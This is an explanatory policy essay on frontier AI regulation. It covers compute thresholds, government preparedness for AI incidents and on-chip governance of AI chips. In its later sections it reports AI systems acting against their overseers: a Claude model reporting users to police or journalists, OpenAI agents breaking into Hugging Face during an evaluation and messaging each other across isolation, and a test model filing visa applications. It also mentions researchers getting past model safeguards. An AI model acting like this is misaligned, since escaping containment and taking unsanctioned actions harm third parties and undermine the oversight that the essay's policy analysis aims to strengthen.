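*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper with two dozen authors including Fist, came out two weeks before the filing. It defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities, such as designing biochemical weapons or evading human control. This definition describes what people fear, but a developer can't easily apply it to a model that doesn't exist yet.

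CNAS and Georgetown's CSET held workshops on the problem that summer, with staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors. Fist drew lessons from them with Helen Toner of CSET, who was then on OpenAI's board. Toner and Fist noticed that some people used "frontier" for models at the cutting edge, a group that changes as the field advances, while others used it for any model above a certain level of risk, which would eventually include models far behind the best ones. They thought regulators should start with the cutting edge, where regulators know least about what models can do.

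They considered compute thresholds useful but incomplete, partly because companies would find creative ways to count their compute. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large transactions into smaller ones. An AI developer might similarly try to divide one training run into several on paper. Workshop participants discussed adding other criteria, such as benchmark scores, development cost or the number of users. A regulator could also set broad criteria and exempt developers who showed that their models were safe.

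For the near term, Toner and Fist favored a registry, in which developers would tell the government about a model's compute, training data, test results and security. They thought licenses for training would be difficult to implement at the time because best practices were immature, agencies had too few AI experts, and heavy rules might drive developers to build systems that the rules didn't cover.

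Fist proposed licenses in July but recommended a registry after the workshops. The positions are compatible, because a registry could give a government the knowledge it needs to run a licensing system later. But the workshops evidently made licensing look harder, at least as a first step.

### How did Scharre project a thousand times GPT-4?

A threshold that suits today's models may not suit those built five years from now. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) estimated how far training compute could grow, using data from the research group Epoch AI. He started from GPT-4, whose final training run in 2022 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $50 million by Epoch's estimate, and assumed that past growth rates would continue.

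| Quantity | Doubling time | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 7.0 months | 5.7 to 8.6 months |
| Computing power per dollar | 25.2 months | 19 to 35 months |
| Cost of the final training run | 9.7 months | 7.3 to 13.5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 8.4 months | 5.3 to 13 months |

Developers rarely publish their costs, so Scharre calculated that row from the two above it. A company gets more compute by buying better chips or by spending more money, and spending must account for whatever growth the chips don't explain:

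1/7.0 − 1/25.2 ≈ 1/9.7

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. At these rates, training compute grows about 1,250-fold from 2022 to 2028 and efficiency grows about 380-fold, so effective compute grows about 475,000-fold. The increase passes a million-fold a few months later.

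At that point one training run would cost around $10 billion. Scharre thought large companies could probably spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if the payoff justified it, but that historically only governments had been able to afford more. He therefore also calculated a slower path, in which the time it takes for costs to double grows by 1.5 months each year. In another version, chips also improve more slowly from 2027 and stop improving by 2035, as transistors approach the size of a single atom. Even with both limits, training compute reaches about 900 times GPT-4's level by 2030, at a cost of $4.3 billion, and effective compute reaches about 3 million times GPT-4's level.

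That explains the vague date in his main finding, "the late 2020s or early 2030s". Scharre called these figures projections, not predictions. He didn't model a shortage of training data or the engineering problem of making 100,000 chips work together. He also left out the possibility that AI would earn companies enough to raise their spending limits, or that it would speed up research.

Projections like these can be far off. In 2022 the researchers Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser assumed that compute would double every 3.4 months, as one study had found for 2012 to 2018. At that rate, the cost of a training run would have passed US GDP by 2026 or 2027, so they concluded that growth had to slow, and later data showed that it had. Scharre's own interval for cost growth puts a training run in 2030 at between $7 billion and $450 billion. His dates vary less because growth is fast under all his assumptions,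 and he projects the first run of 10²⁸ FLOP between 2027 and 2029.

The projection has held up fairly well so far. Epoch later estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Scharre's unlimited trend gives 7.4 × 10²⁶ for 2025, and his version in which cost growth slows gives about 4.7 × 10²⁶. But one model is weak evidence, and leading developers now seldom publish these figures. Nobody can yet check the projected thousandfold increase.

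### Why does a fixed threshold decay?

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's compute. His administration chose the figure because it was higher than any publicly known model had used. The administration had no evidence that models became dangerous at that level of compute, so Scharre regarded the threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

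Better algorithms gradually weaken such a threshold. If efficiency doubles every d months, a developer who waits t months can match a model that took C₀ operations with only

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/d)

If efficiency triples every year, slightly faster than Scharre's central estimate, then after three years a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train takes 27 times less, or about 4 × 10²⁴. It is then far below the threshold, although it is as capable as the models the threshold was meant to cover. At the fast end of Scharre's range, efficiency grows almost fivefold a year, and the compute needed after three years falls below 10²⁴ FLOP.

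| Growth in efficiency | Compute to match a 10²⁶ model after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 13 months (slow end) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Doubles every 8.4 months (central estimate) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²³ |
| Triples every year | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |
| Doubles every 5.3 months (fast end) | 9 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²² |

Chips are also getting cheaper. Scharre estimated that a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would cost $155 million in 2024, and that matching its performance would cost around $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028.

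A fixed threshold also becomes too broad a definition of the frontier as training compute grows. Once the best models are trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, a rule set at 10²⁶ covers models trained with a hundredth as much. It can burden developers well behind the frontier while missing smaller models that have become as capable as the ones it originally targeted. Whether either problem matters depends on why the government chose the threshold.

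### Should regulators raise the threshold or lower it?

Scharre left open whether the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP should change, because nobody knew in early 2024 whether models trained with that much compute would be dangerous. If they turned out to help people make biological weapons, the threshold might have to fall as algorithms improved. If regulators only wanted to watch the most advanced models, it might have to rise. Regulators could also leave it at 10²⁶ to slow the spread of stronger models later. At the rates of algorithmic progress he assumed, developers would need about five years after the first 10²⁸ FLOP model to match it with only 10²⁶ FLOP.

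Fist and colleagues expected the licensing threshold to rise slowly as capabilities and safeguards improved, so that it wouldn't burden small companies. That works only if a given level of capability becomes less dangerous over time, for instance because hospitals and power companies improve their defenses. Otherwise, a rising threshold exempts more and more of the models that worried them.

Lowering the threshold would burden more people. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that licensing could stifle innovation, that China might not follow the same rules, and that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. In 2023 there was a decent answer to the surveillance objection. Fist and colleagues wanted data centers to check the identity of customers who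 bought huge amounts of compute, and calculated that this would affect far less than 1 percent of cloud users. But if a dangerous model costs under $1 million to train, the government has to watch many more people to find the one who is training it, so the objection gets stronger as the threshold falls.

Scharre's main advice was to build the legal framework early, because waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. He thought compute rules would slow but not stop the spread of dangerous capabilities, so he also wanted the government to regulate finished models, for example with export controls on models above a certain threshold. He mentioned licensing only as a proposal from other researchers.

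The US government has since hurriedly restricted the export of finished models. On 12 June 2026, according to War on the Rocks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own employees. Amazon researchers had reportedly just found a way around the models' safeguards, which led to the restriction. A compute threshold seems to have played no part.

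Fist and colleagues instead wanted a regulator to apply known standards to every frontier developer before deployment. Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way complains that the White House now decides such cases ad hoc. In *Check Before Launch*, he calls for mandatory review before release and considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing.

### Does training compute still indicate danger?

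A threshold on training compute assumes that what a model can do depends mostly on how much compute went into building it. Reasoning models weaken that link because they do better when they work longer on a problem, and the extra work happens after training. Suppose that a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task in 2 percent of its attempts. If an attacker can run it 100 times, with independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

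1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The attacker has greatly increased the danger without adding to the model's training compute. A bigger training run also doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model.

Scharre anticipated part of this, noting that people could get more out of a finished model through better prompts, chain-of-thought reasoning or several models working together. He defended the threshold because regulators need some indicator before training begins, and compute is one they can use then. That argument is persuasive for a duty to notify the government but much weaker for a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe.

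In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. A small model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the American threshold, may gain much of the skill of a large model trained with 10²⁷. But the developer needs access to the large model. Fist and colleagues recommended that companies keep frontier models on their own servers, where they can check who is using them and cut off suspicious customers. This would make distillation harder, though a company may struggle to tell a distiller from an ordinary heavy user.

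Open-weight models remove even that control, because anyone can download them and no license can recall them once they are public. Someone produced an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 with only 19 hours of training and posted it online. By Scharre's count, open equivalents appeared 35 months after AlphaFold (which predicts the structure of proteins), 14 months after GPT-3 and seven months after GPT-3.5.

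This is a good argument for acting before release, as Scharre and Fist et al. both proposed. But an American license doesn't bind a Chinese developer that releases its weights, and Americans can download those too.

After the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 showed how much a developer could do with fewer chips, a paper from CNAS (2025) argued that compute was still fundamental to AI leadership. A country with more of it can train the best models, run more copies of them and do more experiments, including those that lead to better algorithms. This is probably right, but it concerns the compute a country needs to stay ahead, which can be enormous even if a single dangerous model needs relatively few chips.

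### Should the law regulate companies instead?

Some critics think regulating individual models is a mistake. A July 2025 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment points out that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. A developer could build a dangerous system from parts that each fall below the threshold. The analysis also rejects the common alternative of regulating uses, because compliance costs can deter customers from adopting AI and so burden developers indirectly.

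A rule that applies to the company avoids having to decide where one model ends and another begins. It could require a large developer to have good security and to manage risks across all its work, including models it never releases. The escapes of summer 2026 strengthen the case for such a rule, because a system can do damage during internal testing, when a rule about deployment may not yet apply.

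But a company rule also needs a threshold, perhaps for revenue or research spending, and it can miss a small firm that distills a dangerous model cheaply. Toner and Fist pointed to a similar gap in rules for general-purpose models, which might not cover an advanced version of a narrow tool such as AlphaFold. Combining the two tests makes sense if the goal is to exempt small companies, but it doesn't address the risk from a small company with a dangerous model.

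### Where do thresholds stand in law?

CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) compared the two prominent compute thresholds that existed by March 2024. Biden's was higher than the compute used to train any model up to then. The European Union's was ten times lower and covered three or four existing systems, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The commentary favored using compute to govern AI, though not in every case, and did not propose licensing when comparing the thresholds. California added a third law in 2025.

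| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | In force for these models since August 2025 |
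| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety information and report critical incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

These laws are closer to the registry and reporting that Toner and Fist recommended than to a licensing system, since none requires a license to train or release a model. California, however, also makes companies publish some of the information. Since 2025, CNAS's work on regulation has shifted toward preparing the government for accidents. Other proposals would use the chips themselves to enforce limits.

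These rules address some weaknesses of compute thresholds. The lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order would have covered some specialized tools. SB 53 counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which matters for reasoning models, and its revenue test partly adopts the company-based approach. In Europe, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

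That flexibility is useful because Europe's threshold is the first that smaller companies will reach. At Scharre's prices, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost roughly $8 million in 2026, compared with about $80 million for one at California's threshold. California's technology department can recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53, but the legislature has to make them.

In 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law, then stop states from setting their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). One national rule would be simpler for developers. But if Congress copied a fixed threshold and gave no agency the power to change it, the threshold would become more and more outdated until Congress acted again.

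## What should the government do before and after an AI accident?

Even a well-written law won't prevent every accident. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, CNAS's November 2025 report, Egan and colleagues focused on three capacities the federal government should have whichever danger arrives first. These are situational awareness (noticing the danger early), policy agility (changing policy quickly) and incident response (containing the damage).

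They described AI risk as a public problem in private hands because the government has the duty to protect the country while companies have most of the technical knowledge. Neither can manage the risk alone. A developer can test its model with questions about nuclear weapons, but judging how dangerous the answers are requires classified knowledge. Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024.

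Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model, when testers encouraged it to take initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. The company drew criticism, although other leading models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability. Google promised in 2024 to publish what its models could do, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing even a brief summary.

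### What was missing from the AI Action Plan?

In July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a program for speeding up American AI. Egan and colleagues considered it a solid foundation but found gaps in all three capacities.

| Capacity | Already in the Action Plan | Gap | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | CAISI evaluates frontier models for national security risks | Too little money; companies share information only if they want to | Make CAISI the lead agency on AI risk and fund it; protect whistleblowers; plan for compulsory sharing and testing |
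| Policy agility | Agencies share more information | No quick way to change policy when a model crosses a dangerous threshold | A White House working group; contingency plans; quarterly reports to Congress |
| Incident response | Updated cyber playbooks; a center for sharing threat information | AI companies have no clear role; nobody investigates afterwards | Include the companies; hold exercises; create a review board; talk to rivals |

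Much of this depends on CAISI, which the Biden administration founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test models before release under voluntary agreements, and both said it helped them find weaknesses in their safeguards. But it received only $10 million to $20 million in fiscal 2025, while its British counterpart was due to get $88 million the next year.

The CNAS authors proposed $59.2 million a year. They assumed 100 employees on salaries of $190,000, plus 80 percent for benefits and overhead:

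100 × $190,000 × 1.8 = $34.2 million

Contracts, grants, events and travel add $20 million, and computing adds $5 million. The salary is close to the federal maximum, but OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity for similar work. A bigger budget would therefore let CAISI hire more people, but it would not make CAISI competitive for the best candidates.

Whistleblowers could tell the government what a company leaves out. Existing laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but a dangerous model may not be illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. The bill was still in committee that November.

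If voluntary sharing failed, Egan and colleagues wanted officials to have a plan ready to make companies share information and test their models. The plan would identify the legal powers the government could use and any it still needed. One possibility was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president subpoena information from industry for national defense. Its main powers had lapsed on 30 September 2025, so even this option required Congress to act.

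The main argument for policy agility is that AI advances faster than the government can regulate it. A federal regulation typically takes two to three years. In the 180 days between Trump's order for an AI plan and the plan's delivery, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled. The authors wanted officials to write policy playbooks in advance, listing the government's powers for each kind of danger and the people they must notify. Preparation matters especially for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

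To prepare to respond to AI incidents, agencies first need to agree on what counts as one. Egan and colleagues suggested a definition that includes attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that endanger infrastructure or national security. Agencies and companies would then rehearse their response together. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had already run two such exercises in 2024, and the first included OpenAI and Microsoft.

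The authors also wanted an AI Security Review Board to investigate accidents. Its model, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had examined how Chinese hackers got into US government email through Microsoft's systems in 2023, and blamed the company's inadequate security culture. But that board completed only three major investigations, had part-time members and couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The proposed board would have full-time members and subpoena power, and would offer companies some protection from liability in return for cooperation.

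An accident can also cross borders. After Chernobyl, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention on helping each other in nuclear emergencies. CNAS researchers wanted similar contact with adversaries during AI incidents, and suggested that American and Chinese officials, academics and companies begin by discussing how to respond.

### Would an accident set American AI back?

Egan and colleagues argued that these measures would protect the AI industry as well as the public. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, they wrote, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years, even though nobody died at Three Mile Island and the plant's containment prevented any significant release of radiation. They feared that an AI accident could cause a similar overreaction, particularly because a 2024 Pew survey had found that twice as many Americans expected AI to hurt the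 country as to help it.

To illustrate the cost, they estimated that a world powered entirely by nuclear energy would have had about 5,300 deaths from accidents and pollution in 2024. With coal, the figure would have been 4.4 million. They used data from Our World in Data, which puts deaths per terawatt-hour at about 0.03 for nuclear power and 24.6 for coal. Working backwards gives

4,400,000 / 24.6 ≈ 179,000 terawatt-hours

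That is roughly all the energy the world uses, including fuel for cars and furnaces. The world's electricity comes to only about 31,000 terawatt-hours. At the same rates, producing it would cause around 900 deaths if it all came from nuclear power and 760,000 if it all came from coal.

Coal is about 800 times deadlier than nuclear power per unit of electricity, but no accident ever forced a choice between using only coal and using only nuclear. Three Mile Island only stopped reactors that utilities would otherwise have built. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If a coal plant produces that electricity instead, about 190 more people die each year. That is a lot of deaths for each reactor not built, but the total depends on how many reactors the accident stopped.

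American utilities' reactor orders fell from around 40 in 1973 to only a handful a year from 1975 to 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected, and construction and borrowing had become more expensive. The accident probably deepened the slump, since stricter rules and public opposition made new plants riskier to finance, but it doesn't explain the whole 30-year gap. Another CNAS commentary associated the accident with a global decline in reactor construction, which is difficult to interpret for the same reason.

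Aviation may be a better comparison. Egan and colleagues used it to show that regulation can build trust, noting that early airline leaders asked for federal safety standards to reassure passengers. People still fly despite many crashes since then, because they depend on air travel and expect investigators to find out what went wrong. Many businesses now depend on AI in a similar way, so an accident seems less likely to stop the technology than the nuclear comparison suggests. The role of investigators in aviation is also a good reason to create a review board for AI accidents.

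Like Three Mile Island, the known AI escapes of 2026 killed no one. So far the escapes have led only to weeks-long pauses and voluntary promises, much less than the 30-year halt that followed Three Mile Island. An accident with many deaths could still produce a very different reaction.

### How prepared was the government in 2026?

The harshest federal action of the summer came in June, before any publicly known escape, when the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Amazon's chief executive had told the treasury secretary what his researchers found about the models' safeguards, and the order followed a 24-hour scramble.

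The government could evidently act fast, but it had no standard process for checking Amazon's claim or choosing a milder remedy. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's letter didn't specify the security concern. The legal basis was also doubtful, because the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

A policy playbook might have helped with all of this by specifying which experts would test the claim and whether export law applied. The episode supports a modest version of the warning about overreaction, since an unprepared government tends to use whatever powers it has. Politics may also have contributed. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Rasser, a former head of CNAS's Technology program, thought a fair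 process was necessary whether or not the order was retaliation.

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in situational awareness. OpenAI's agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A government that relied on developers to report attacks would have learned about this one from the victim first.

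The investigation was fairly quick. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board had taken almost a year over its Microsoft case. METR found that some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined in. But METR can't subpoena a company that refuses to help, so a public board is still needed.

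The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished a framework for testing advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework was voluntary and covered hacking. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the start date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but hiding the whole framework is harder to justify, because outsiders can't tell whether it covers agents that escape during a company's own tests.

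US Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill, in September. After the Hugging Face attack, he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

The administration instead relied on another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). An auditor could help the government learn about problems earlier, but the Accord is legally unenforceable and a company can still refuse to cooperate.

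### What has changed since October?

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August, and one in May. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise any agency's systems. The next day, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Its statement mentioned no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Egan and colleagues had wanted officials to decide in advance which legal powers they would use.

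Incident response has improved more. In October, CAISI, CISA and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling agents that get around their operators' controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. The practices fill part of the gap in the playbooks and would apply to a case like Hugging Face if the developer follows them.

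CAISI itself is in worse shape. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center gets $10 million a year, about a sixth of what the CNAS authors proposed.

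Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the center more influence and money, which it would need to lead other agencies on AI risk. Critics worry that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, and that outsiders would have trouble noticing without published findings.

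Some technical work continues. Scale AI has released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, and they answered most of the questions they recognized as having potentially harmful uses. That result is useful, but a chemistry test wouldn't have helped anyone foresee agents breaking into another company.

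### Too little compulsion, or too much too soon?

Critics of voluntary measures can cite most of what happened in 2026 as evidence. Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with purpose-built emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening Executive Order 14409 and objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs based on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence.

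Egan and colleagues would make information sharing compulsory only if evidence showed that the voluntary system was failing. But when a company stops sharing, the government loses much of the evidence it would need to see the failure. Whistleblowers and victims can supply some of it, though often late. Even if the law required sharing, a company couldn't report something it hadn't noticed. Anthropic disclosed the May visa application about five months later, and a reporting law would have sped up the disclosure only if the company already knew about the application. So the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents properly.

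The opposite objection is that governments will regulate before they understand the danger. The CNAS authors partly agreed. In early 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed a letter calling for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. The authors thought such a pause would have deprived the United States of transformative breakthroughs.

They also cited the European Union as a warning. European organizations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2 percent in 2024. The EU AI Act can't explain much of that drop, since its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Older rules, such as the EU's data protection law, may have contributed, but Europe was also losing AI researchers to better-paid American jobs. The authors acknowledged that regulation alone doesn't determine a region's competitiveness.

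The objection is weak against exercises, playbooks or a review board, which demand little of developers and would be useful even if today's forecasts turn out wrong. It is stronger against compulsory testing before release, which takes time. If a model stays at the frontier for six months, a four-week test takes about 15 percent of that period. A tester with too few staff would take longer, so companies that worry about delay have a reason to want a well-funded CAISI. OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

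## Could AI chips enforce the rules themselves?

A reporting law works only if a company knows what its systems are doing and tells the government. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes on-chip governance, a check that would depend less on the company's word. Security features in AI chips would verify or limit how people use the chips.

They expected export controls to be an early use. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers have got some through. Controls strict enough to prevent this would hurt American chip firms and honest customers. If a chip stopped working when it reached a banned buyer, narrower controls could be enough.

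### What would go into the chip?

An AI accelerator is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the computation in training a model. The most common kind of accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which companies first built for video games.

Few companies can make a good AI chip. Nvidia, the largest supplier, designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and it relies on machines from a few suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands. So only a few allied governments would have to agree to put the same security features in every cutting-edge AI chip.

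Most of these features are familiar. A hardware root of trust is a small protected circuit that the rest of the chip's security depends on. Among other things, it guards a secret key that other software can't read. Firmware is the low-level software that runs the chip. The manufacturer signs each version by attaching a code that only someone with the manufacturer's own secret key could produce. When the chip starts, the root of trust checks this signature before the firmware can run, a procedure called secure boot. If anyone has changed even one character of the firmware, the check fails.

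Remote attestation lets a distant verifier find out what the chip is running. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with a fingerprint of its firmware. Without the random number, an owner could record one valid response and keep replaying it.

An operating license is like a software subscription. The chip works only while its license is current, and the manufacturer or a regulator has to renew it periodically. Under the CNAS proposal, a security module on every data center AI chip would stop the chip from working if its firmware was out of date or, where the rules required a license, if that license had expired.

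### How would one export work?

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys 10,000 accelerators. The US export license bars the company from reselling them and requires it to report any training run above a set amount of compute. Before shipping the chips, the manufacturer records each one's identity and loads a 90-day operating license.

When the company switches on a chip, secure boot checks the firmware. Shortly before the 90 days are up, a license server sends the chip a random number. The chip sends back a signed answer that identifies the chip, its firmware and the number of operations it has done in large training runs. If this fits the terms of the export license, the server sends a new operating license that works only on that chip. If the company has broken the terms or won't take part, the server doesn't send a new license and the chip stops working.

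The count comes from a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that even the owner can't inspect or alter, so the regulator can trust it without seeing the model or the training data. The regulator learns that a particular chip is genuine, has approved firmware and stayed below the limit.

The license server can't identify who has a chip, because a smuggled chip would send the same responses as before. Someone would have to discover the sale another way and report it to the server. Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore wanted a system for tracking who owns each chip, with inspections where necessary.

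The length of the license matters too. In the earlier example, ten thousand chips can train a large model in about 17 days. A smuggler who got them just after a 90-day renewal could finish five such runs before the license expired. With weekly licenses, the smuggler couldn't finish even one, but an outage of more than a week at the license server could shut down legitimate data centers around the world.

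### How secure would it have to be?

Much of the technology is already in use. iPhones block unauthorized apps, Google remotely checks the chips in its data centers for signs of compromise, and many online games rely on a security chip to prevent cheating. Nvidia's training chips had secure cryptographic modules, according to a Wired story that CNAS (2024) excerpted. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security showed that the security module in an Intel processor could restrict unauthorized use of an AI model.

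Commercial security features mostly protect a chip's owner from outsiders, but under export controls the owner may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and plenty of time and money. The three authors considered minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A minimally adversarial setting might involve a cloud company in an allied country with little reason to cheat. A covert adversary would cheat if it could, but fears getting caught because it wants to keep buying chips. An open adversary, such as a hostile government with good laboratories, doesn't care whether it gets caught.

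A firmware update could put an early version of the license on exported chips fairly soon, as an extra precaution. The next step would be tamper-evident hardware, on which any interference leaves a permanent trace. That should deter covert cheating if inspectors visit occasionally, but if a government won't let them in, the hardware would have to be tamper-proof. The authors estimated that leading firms, if willing, could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of serious work.

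Research since then suggests that even the first stage is harder than it sounds. The plan in *Secure, Governable Chips* depends on forcing owners to install patched firmware. Nvidia's H100 seems to have some protection against going back to an older version, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this is probably not secure enough, so new chips could be needed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a firmware switch as the quickest option but warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point could defeat it. It proposes instead spreading thousands of small security blocks through each future chip, with each block checking for a current authorization. That should be much harder to defeat, but it wouldn't affect chips that companies have already sold.

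Aarne and his co-authors wanted the White House to set up an interagency group, led by the standards agency NIST, to get these mechanisms into all export-controlled data center AI chips. The Commerce Department would encourage the work by promising chip firms access to foreign markets if their products had specified security features. This promise would cost taxpayers nothing and might appeal to firms that had lost a lot of revenue to export restrictions. NIST would also support outside research on topics such as tamper-proof enclosures.

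The government would then pay people to attack the results. The authors suggested starting with a public prize for finding security flaws in existing AI chips. Export licenses would depend on how well a chip's defenses held up, so a mechanism would have to work in lower-risk places before anyone relied on it in China. American diplomats would work on common standards with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. The authors also advised chip firms to start early, since those with working security features would be the first to benefit from any new market access.

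### Locating, limiting and verifying

On-chip governance has three aims, and achieving one doesn't guarantee achieving another.

| Aim | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find out where chips are | Chips that can prove their identity; servers that time their replies, or inspectors | In limited commercial use; Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking |
| Limit what chips can do | A way to stop or restrict a chip that its owner can't remove | Designs and early demonstrations |
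| Verify an agreement on AI training | Records of what many chips did together, which rival governments both trust | Research |

The first is the easiest because a chip can't answer a message before the message arrives. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a "landmark" server at a known location that sends a signal, or ping, to a chip and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most

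d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometers

away. A reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers, and mainland China is about twice as far. A slow reply is ambiguous, because the network may simply be busy.

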